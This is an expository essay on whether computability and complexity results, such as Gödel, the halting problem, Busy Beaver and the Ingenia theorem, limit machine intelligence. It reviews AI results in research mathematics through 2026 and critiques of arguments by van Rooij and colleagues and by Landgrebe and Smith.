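Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we had such a program, we could use it to build another, D, which takes any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. If D were given its own text, it would stop only if it didn't stop, and run forever only if it did. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

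The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, turns this into something like a scale. When all the Turing machines with *n* states that use only the symbols 0 and 1 are started on a tape of zeros, some run forever and others eventually stop. BB(*n*) is the longest run, in steps, among those that stop.

Anyone who knows BB(5) can decide whether any given five-state machine ever stops by running it for BB(5) steps. If it is still going, it will never stop. A program that calculated BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If people could see in general which machines stop, they should be able to keep finding BB(*n*) for larger *n*.

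| States | Number of machines | BB(*n*) | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | 1962 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 17 trillion | 47,176,870 | 2024 |
| 6 | 60 quadrillion | Unknown | – |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record-holder in 1989. It took another 35 years to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Most of that proof came from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group of mostly amateurs that Tristan Stérin started in 2022.

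The group first removed machines that were effectively duplicates, which left fewer than 200 million. They then wrote programs to detect the different ways a machine can run forever. The simplest check whether a machine has returned to an earlier state with the same tape, or keeps repeating a pattern as it moves along the tape. Other programs search for a description that covers every situation the machine can reach but none in which it stops.

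Thirteen machines needed proofs of their own. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after about 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one. In 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys finished the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. People devised the methods and computers applied them to millions of cases, so the result can't be credited to either alone.

The six-state problem is much harder. In 2025 the group found a machine that stops only after more than 10^10^10^… steps, a tower of exponents with ten million tens. A machine found later runs even longer before stopping. That year it was still unknown whether over a thousand other six-state machines ever stop.

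One of these, called Antihydra, amounts to a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1½, rounding down each time, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers in the list ever become more than twice as common as the even ones. The eight numbers above include six even numbers and two odd ones. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly run forever. In 2025 nobody knew how to prove this. An LLM could give the same informal argument as a person.

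In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a Turing machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't be used to prove this. Most mathematicians are confident that it never stops, mainly because no one has found a contradiction in a century of work with the axioms. A computer program could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

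The Busy Beaver results don't refute Penrose, who could say that human insight takes time. But they show no sign that humans can solve halting problems that machines couldn't.

### Machines at research mathematics

Lucas and Penrose's claim is narrower than the popular idea that machines lack mathematical insight. The popular idea is much easier to test because machines can attempt the same problems as mathematicians.

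FrontierMath Tier 4 was the hardest level of a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It began as 50 research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

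The two scores cover different sets of problems, since Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark. Even so, faulty answers can't explain most of the rise from 5%. A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to many of them. Tier 4 also has no good human score. In a 2025 contest on easier FrontierMath problems, teams of mathematicians and students averaged 19% in about four and a half hours.

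Open problems avoid the first of these difficulties because they have no known answer that could leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but it had only found solutions that were already published. In January 2026 an AI system solved number 728 on the standard list more or less on its own, with a computer-checked proof. The next month, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes. The strongest entries got roughly half right.

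On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a more important result. An unreleased OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface can't grow much faster than *n*. Erdős had posed the problem in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported in August that the disproof had already inspired further research. That suggests specialists accept it, although this is the company's own account.

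### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed progress covers roughly 9% of them.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

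The main tool for checking these results is Lean, a language in which people or machines can write out a proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean has several independently written kernels, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all.

Complete Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the results. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Nearly eight weeks later, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent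 advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

A valid Lean proof can still mislead if the statement in the code is not the one people care about, so people have to check that the two match. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. Two of OpenAI's most famous claims show why this check matters. Both concern Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that each carried a $1 million reward.

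In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find it, and that writing and checking a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, took another 17. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

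The other claim is more doubtful. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. After the Lean code came out in November, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The code could be free of errors and still not solve that part of the problem.

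### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alpöge's colleagues soon cut the proof to about 76,000 lines with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors in the short version, and that Sutherland's separate checks also went well. There is still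 no complete written account that people can follow, and the organisation behind the Millennium Prizes has not yet recognised the proof.

This is the best-checked of the major results, but it doesn't clearly show that machines have surpassed people. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and it is unclear how much he contributed. A few hours after his announcement, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If the proof is correct, at least one person could solve the problem too.

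### Have the machines refuted Lucas and Penrose?

Strictly speaking, machine proofs in Lean don't refute Lucas's argument. Lean is a formal system, so every theorem proved in it follows from fixed rules, and Gödel's theorem never prevented machines from finding such proofs. Lucas expected machines to outdo human minds at many things. He needs only one sentence per machine that the machine can't prove, and it still couldn't prove that sentence even if it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

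The results are more awkward for Penrose, who thought that all mathematical understanding, not just that of Gödel sentences, went beyond computation. He suggested that it depended on undiscovered physics in the brain. He could say that the machines found their proofs without understanding them, or that their understanding came from the human mathematics in their training data. But if a machine without understanding can prove the same theorems as a mathematician, then a mathematics test cannot measure understanding.

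The search for new axioms is probably the closest thing to a fair test of Gödel's kind of insight, since new axioms let mathematicians go beyond a formal system. The standard axioms of set theory can't settle the continuum hypothesis, a question about the possible sizes of infinite sets, and Gödel hoped that people would discover further axioms that could. Machines could propose axioms too, but set theorists have argued about the existing candidates for over sixty years without agreeing on one, so nobody yet has a rule for scoring proposals from humans or machines.

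## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have proved that no method could produce human-like AI by learning from human behaviour without an astronomical amount of time or data. Gödel's theorem, by contrast, would restrict a machine even if it had unlimited time. If the newer result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is right, it is a much better basis for a limit claim than Lucas's argument, because it concerns ordinary behaviour instead of one odd sentence per machine.

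### Why some problems take too long

One sure way to find a program that fits some data is to try every program up to a certain length. There are 2^*K* programs of *K* bits. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a billion per second, and how long a method that needed only *K*³ steps would take.

| *K* | Trying all 2^*K* programs | A method with *K*³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 0.00003 seconds |
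| 50 | 13 days | 0.0001 seconds |
| 60 | 37 years | 0.0002 seconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 0.001 seconds |

Each extra bit doubles the time in the second column. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and *intractable* if no method does. Learning human behaviour by trying every program is slow, and the theorem is supposed to show that no other method would be fast enough either.

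### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is named after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers do. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour that contain no errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and her co-authors also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist and the only difficulty is finding it.

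They call the task AI-by-Learning. Given examples from a source *D* and a length limit *K*, Dr. Ingenia has to find a program for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance.

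| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | The source of the examples, which pair situations with what people did | Chats between people |
| *s* | A situation, described in at most *n* bits | A message of up to 100 bits |
| *K* | The greatest length the program may have | The memory available |
| *B* | All possible behaviours | 1,000 possible replies |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviours people might show in situation *s* | 10 sensible replies |
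| *ε*(*n*) | The required margin over chance | 1/*n*², or 0.01% |
| *δ*(*n*) | The required probability that the learning works | 1/*n*, or 1% |

In the example, a random reply would be sensible 1% of the time, so the chatbot has to be sensible only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia is even allowed to fail to produce such a chatbot in 99 attempts out of 100.

Both margins must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large. They can shrink as situations get more complicated, but not exponentially fast. This standard is so low that a proof that nobody could reach it would be a very strong result.

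### The link to a problem known to be hard

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example consists of a string *x* of *n* bits and a one-bit answer *y*, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right answer.
- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

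If *n* is 100 and *c* is ½, the limit in the second case is ½ + 1/2¹⁰, or about 50.1%. The problem is to tell from examples which case applies.

A fast learning method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the only human-like behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 50%.
2. Run the learning method on the examples, with *K* equal to *k*.
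3. Test the resulting program on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats 50%, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so the learning method will find one that beats chance if it gets enough attempts. In the chance case no such program exists. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

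The last step is to show that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. Whether one does is the P versus NP question, another of the Millennium Prize problems. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the Ingenia theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that even fast methods that use random numbers can't solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this too, so it isn't a serious weakness. But the assumption excludes only methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of *n*. It doesn't imply that the time must grow as fast as 2^*n*, or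 that any particular *n* is infeasible.

### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its broad abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call current systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that building human-like AI piece by piece wouldn't help, because any tractable way to make and combine the pieces would also be a tractable way to solve the whole problem.

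They mainly dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and coming soon. They don't claim that the mind is more than a computer or that human-like AI is impossible in principle, and they don't deny that machines can master a narrow task such as chess.

The theorem is also about behaving like people, not surpassing them. A brilliant Go move that no person would ever play would count as a failure by this standard. So even if the theorem were correct, machines could still outscore people on every test in this report.

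### Human data or any data?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof never uses any fact about human behaviour. *D* stands for what people do in various situations in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but it can be almost any source of data in the proof. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but leaves open whether a fast method could learn from human behaviour.

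The difference is like that between a type of puzzle that is hard in general and a particular puzzle that is hard. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, and it is NP-hard in general. But if each condition mentions only two variables, it can be solved quickly. Showing that a particular SAT puzzle is hard therefore requires facts about that puzzle, not just the general result.

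Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Without any changes, the proof would then imply that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but machines have done this well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", which van Rooij and her co-authors don't give. They do restrict *D* to sources that an efficient process could produce. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, because an efficient process can also produce gibberish, or scramble its input in a way that nobody can reverse. Real behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

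This is why built-in assumptions matter. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other. But on photographs, networks designed to detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture learn far faster than most alternatives. The theorem doesn't rule out a similarly good design for learning human behaviour. Guerzhoy admits that he hasn't shown that such a design exists, or that anyone would find it.

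Van Rooij and her co-authors made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in several ways, so they say the real task is at least as hard as hers. But they also required the learning method to cope with data no person would ever produce, which could make her task much harder than the real one.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to show that the theorem fails as a proof about human-like AI. Elsewhere, van Rooij and Guest repeat their claim that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale, but this claim needs evidence about human behaviour that the theorem doesn't supply.

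### Go, translation and childhood

Go is a simple test of how far the theorem reaches, with board positions as the situations and professionals' moves as the behaviours. The neural network that a Go forum member dismissed in 2015 correctly predicted about 55% of professionals' moves, while a random legal move would match less than 1% of the time. If human behaviour in general were as hard to learn as the worst data in the proof, there would be no obvious reason for Go to be easier.

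Defenders of the theorem could reply that Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, while human life is open-ended. The reply has some merit, because a theorem about what happens as *n* grows can't show that any one size of board is too hard. But it can't show that the situations people face are too hard either, because their size is limited by what a person can see, hear and remember.

Translation is a better test because it is open-ended and belongs to language, one of the broad abilities the paper says its argument covers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and hardly any of them would be an acceptable translation of a given sentence. The chance level is therefore practically zero, and LLMs easily beat it.

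In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues came closer to doing Dr. Ingenia's actual task. They further trained an existing language model on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted new people's choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. That is a good reason not to treat Centaur as a model of the human mind, but the theorem's standard is much lower, and Centaur clearly meets it on the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

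Children are an even more awkward case for the proof. A child sees what other people do in various situations and, after some years, behaves much as they do. This is close to AI-by-Learning, with fewer and messier examples. A defender could say that evolution has prepared the child's brain for human behaviour, but Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including one with the same preparation. Finding such a method may be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

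Evolution is a less clear counterexample because it happened to produce people, without any examples of human behaviour to work from. Producing some kind of intelligent animal may be much easier than matching a particular one. Engineers who want a machine to outperform people don't have to reproduce human behaviour either.

### The worst case and the usual case

An NP-hard problem has no fast method that works on *every* case, if the usual assumptions are right. Many of the cases people care about can still be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter.

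The standard theory of learning is strict in the same way. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a learner has to cope with every function in a class and every source of examples. Nobody has proved that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average.

The worst-case data in Hirahara's proof are unlike most human conversations. Each example hides a secret bit in a long string. Hirahara splits the bit into shares, so that only certain groups of shares reveal it, and encrypts each share with its own key. A program that contains the keys for one of those groups can always recover the bit. The shortest such program contains the keys for the smallest group, and finding that group is NP-hard.

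Hirahara points out that even for these data, it is easy to find *some* program that fits, but hard to decide whether a short one exists. The easy program is only about as long as the input, so if every situation were as long as a novel, the program would take up about a megabyte. An LLM takes up hundreds of thousands of times as much. The difficulty in the proof therefore comes from a tight limit on the program's length, which AI companies don't face.

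Other kinds of data are probably too hard for any program, however long, to learn. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, cites a result that a fast method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography. He also proves that if a generator produces data that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits, the best efficient model of that data is almost the same as tossing a coin for each bit.

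That is a real limit on machine learning, but it gives people no advantage, because a person who doesn't know the generator's secret starting value can't predict its output either. To support the claim that machines will never surpass humans in some part of intelligence, someone would have to find data that people can learn from but machines can't.

### What a transformer can't do in one pass

Some proofs do identify tasks that a particular kind of machine can't do. Most LLMs are *transformers*, networks that process text through a fixed series of layers, typically about a hundred. To produce the next word or piece of a word, the model sends the text through the layers once, so the number of sequential steps is the same however long the text is.

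Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and a list gives the positions of the two cups to swap at each turn. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, which takes more steps when the list is longer. If the ball starts at position 2, swapping the cups at positions 2 and 4 moves it to position 4, and then swapping the cups at positions 1 and 4 moves it to position 1.

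In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can do no more in one pass than a circuit of fixed depth. If a widely believed conjecture about such circuits is true, some lists will be too long for a transformer of this kind to find the ball in one pass, no matter how it was trained.

But the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a shallow network can compute it. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can in principle solve every tractable problem if they are allowed to write enough intermediate steps.

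Fortnow compares this to how a Turing machine works. The model doesn't need to keep all its notes, because it can continue from the latest state alone. It can also write and run a program, for instance to multiply large numbers.

The limit therefore applies to a single pass, not to a system that uses many passes or other tools. People have a similar limit, since hardly anyone could glance at a list of a thousand swaps and say where the ball ends up.

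These results show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Even a model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time would get through a thousand swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Having the model write a short program to follow the ball would avoid most of this risk, because a computer can repeat a simple step a million times without a mistake.

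## Whether human intelligence can be modelled at all

Van Rooij and her co-authors took it for granted that some program behaves like a person, and asked how long it would take to find one. The usual reason for believing that such a program exists comes from physics:

1. A brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. So a computer could do whatever a brain does.

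In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines will never match human intelligence. They accept that the mind is physical, but they think nobody will ever have the mathematical model needed to simulate it.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Step 2 is a short form of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The original Church-Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch claimed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) points out that "perfectly" applies only to inputs and outputs. A simulated brain would have to answer a question as the real one would, but nothing inside the computer would have to resemble a neuron.

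Deutsch thought his principle underlay the Church-Turing thesis, but *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that it does not. The thesis is about what can be calculated with pencil and paper, so someone can accept it and still doubt Deutsch's principle about nature.

Nobody has proved the principle. *Quantum gravity computers* cites successful simulations of cars in wind tunnels and of unbuilt bridges as evidence for it. Genewein and colleagues say a similar claim about Turing machines is widely accepted, though they mention Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics no computer can reproduce. There is no good evidence for such physics, so step 2 is probably true.

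Modelling human intelligence may, however, take an absurd amount of computation. Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't reproduce quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted. An ordinary computer can still simulate a quantum computer, but it needs exponentially more time, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Writing down the full quantum state of 50 particles with two possible states each generally takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a million billion. For 300 particles it takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has about 10²⁶ particles.

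The practical argument therefore depends on whether some coarser description of the brain, such as its neurons and their connections, is enough for intelligence. The principle doesn't establish whether it is, or how to find the right program or measure a brain's starting state.

### What a large enough network can represent

A second argument for machines uses the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. According to the theorem, for any continuous function whose inputs stay within a fixed range, and any allowed error, however small, there is a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output that stays within that error over the whole range.

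For example, suppose a network has to calculate *x*² for any number between 0 and 1, using units whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Ten of these units, added together with the right weights, produce a chain of ten straight segments that is never wrong by more than 0.0025. A hundred units reduce the largest error to 0.000025. If intelligent behaviour is also a function, from everything a person has sensed to what they do next, some network should come as close to it as we like.

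Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept the theorem but point out that it shows only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. It also applies only within the chosen range. The output of our ten-unit network follows a straight line for inputs above 1, so for an input of 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100.

They also doubt that there is any stable function to approximate, because living things and their surroundings keep changing. This argument is less convincing. Someone may answer the same question differently on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday, but if the input includes Monday's events, the function can stay the same. No two inputs will then ever be identical, so the network has to generalise from situations that are only similar. The theorem doesn't cover whether it can learn to do this.

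### The argument from complex systems

In simplified form, the book's argument is:

1. Artificial general intelligence needs technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. That takes a mathematical model that can predict how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system, so artificial general intelligence is impossible.

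Landgrebe and Smith compare it to a perpetual motion machine, and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour engineers can capture in equations. A nuclear reactor, though complicated, is a logic system while it works normally, but becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. Complex systems, such as the weather, evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

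Their most precise argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, one person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll it once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although the player loses money in three of the four cases.

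Average wealth rises by 5% a round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But over a long game, a player's wealth falls by about 5% a round, because they win about as often as they lose. One win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round.

| Rounds | Average over all possible histories | Player with equal wins and losses |
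|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few enormous winners keep the average up.

Training reduces a machine learning model's average error on past examples. A low error suggests the model will do well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represented. If they are right, a model could do very well on all the data collected so far and still fail on new situations.

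### Does non-ergodic mean unlearnable?

A few lines of code can model Peters's gamble exactly, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case doesn't carry over to real complex systems, but it shows that non-ergodicity can't be what makes a system impossible to model. Their argument depends on the world changing in ways that can't be predicted from the past, a separate property that the gamble lacks because its rule never changes.

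Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We pick one at random and keep tossing it. Averaged over both possible picks, half the tosses are heads, but in any single run the proportion settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. A program whose predictions were based only on the overall average would always give heads a 50% chance, while one that also uses the tosses so far can do better. After eight heads in ten tosses, the odds are 531,441 to 1 that we picked the first coin, so the program should predict heads with a probability of about 90%.

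Neural networks can learn to adapt their predictions to the sequence they are given. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences from many biased coins, whose predictions improved as they saw more of a sequence. It argues that training a network well on non-ergodic data necessarily produces this ability.

A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the networks were tested on the kind of coin they had been trained on, whereas life produces new kinds of situation. Existing mathematical guarantees have similar limits. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman and Starosta, 2026) proves that an optimally trained transformer can make its prediction error as small as we like, given enough data and context. But the proof covers only sources that are ergodic with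 unchanging statistics, or that satisfy filter stability, which roughly means that a wrong initial guess about the source's hidden state stops mattering over time.

Human life may well satisfy neither condition, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that these guarantees don't cover it. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. Most children grow up to cope with adult life, though nobody can guarantee that they will.

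The theory of ideal learning also shows that ergodicity isn't essential for prediction. Genewein and colleagues note that their Universal AI needs only an environment that a computer could simulate, even if that environment is non-ergodic or its statistics change. An impossibility proof would therefore need some further assumption besides non-ergodicity. The theory doesn't help anyone build a machine, though, since no program can run Universal AI exactly.

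### People learn from a limited past too

People live in the same changing world as machines and have seen much less of it than an LLM has read about. If a limited sample of the past were never enough to cope with the future, people would fail too. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a similar point about incomplete models of the world, which people act on all the time.

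Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They think evolution produced this ability, and that nobody can explain how even a parrot uses it to look for food somewhere new.

If brains can cope with a non-ergodic world, then neither non-ergodicity nor the small number of past examples makes intelligence impossible. The remaining claim is that engineers can't model whatever lets brains cope, and so can't give it to a machine.

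### How exact would a copy of a brain have to be?

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies to the argument from physics:

- The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is only a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it.
- A simulation needs the right equations and starting state, and nobody could measure these for 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment.

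The reply about measurement is the strongest, because nobody will record the state of every particle in a brain, and the principle does not solve this problem.

But intelligence probably doesn't depend on every particle. Heat constantly moves the molecules in a brain, and a cup of coffee changes its chemistry, yet the person stays intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and brain disease can badly disrupt thinking, but this shows only that some physical details matter. A copy also wouldn't need to match any particular person. As Rapaport says, it would only have to fall within the range of human intelligence, which is wide.

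A partial model of a brain can already make useful predictions without including the state of every molecule. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain from a map of its connections, using the same simple rule for every neuron. The simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to tastes and that the fly needs to start feeding. It covered only about 125,000 neurons, so it is a long way from a simulation of a person.

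The reply about a single history seems irrelevant, because each of us has only one history too, and we don't have to predict our whole environment to be intelligent. If a simulated brain answered new questions as well as the original person would have, it would get the same score on any test.

Their comparison with weather forecasts is a better objection, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculation produces a real answer, and Rapaport argues that thinking is more like calculation than like a storm because it consists of processing information. This is plausible for anything we can measure by someone's answers, although it doesn't settle whether the simulation would be conscious.

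### Can't, or can't yet?

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, also objects to the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled. He argues that "cannot" could mean either that mathematicians do not currently know how to model a complex system adequately or that doing so is logically impossible. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith give evidence for the first and then conclude the second.

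Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and give the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that a program that solves the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They argue that modelling complex systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, that nobody has proposed one, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

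He adds that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and denies that they are incomprehensible. They reply that the textbook uses the word for natural processes that follow laws, not for programs that anyone could write. They also argue that the limit is not technical, because mathematics can describe only regularities and the biology of the human brain limits what mathematics people can do.

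That last claim could be true, but it is a forecast about future mathematicians, not a theorem. The forecast is also uncertain, because machines now contribute to mathematics too. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that such help will be enough, but they haven't proved this either.

### Do engineers need to model the brain?

The weakest step in the book's argument is probably step 2, which claims that the only way to build artificial general intelligence is to emulate the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He compares the whole argument to saying that we can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

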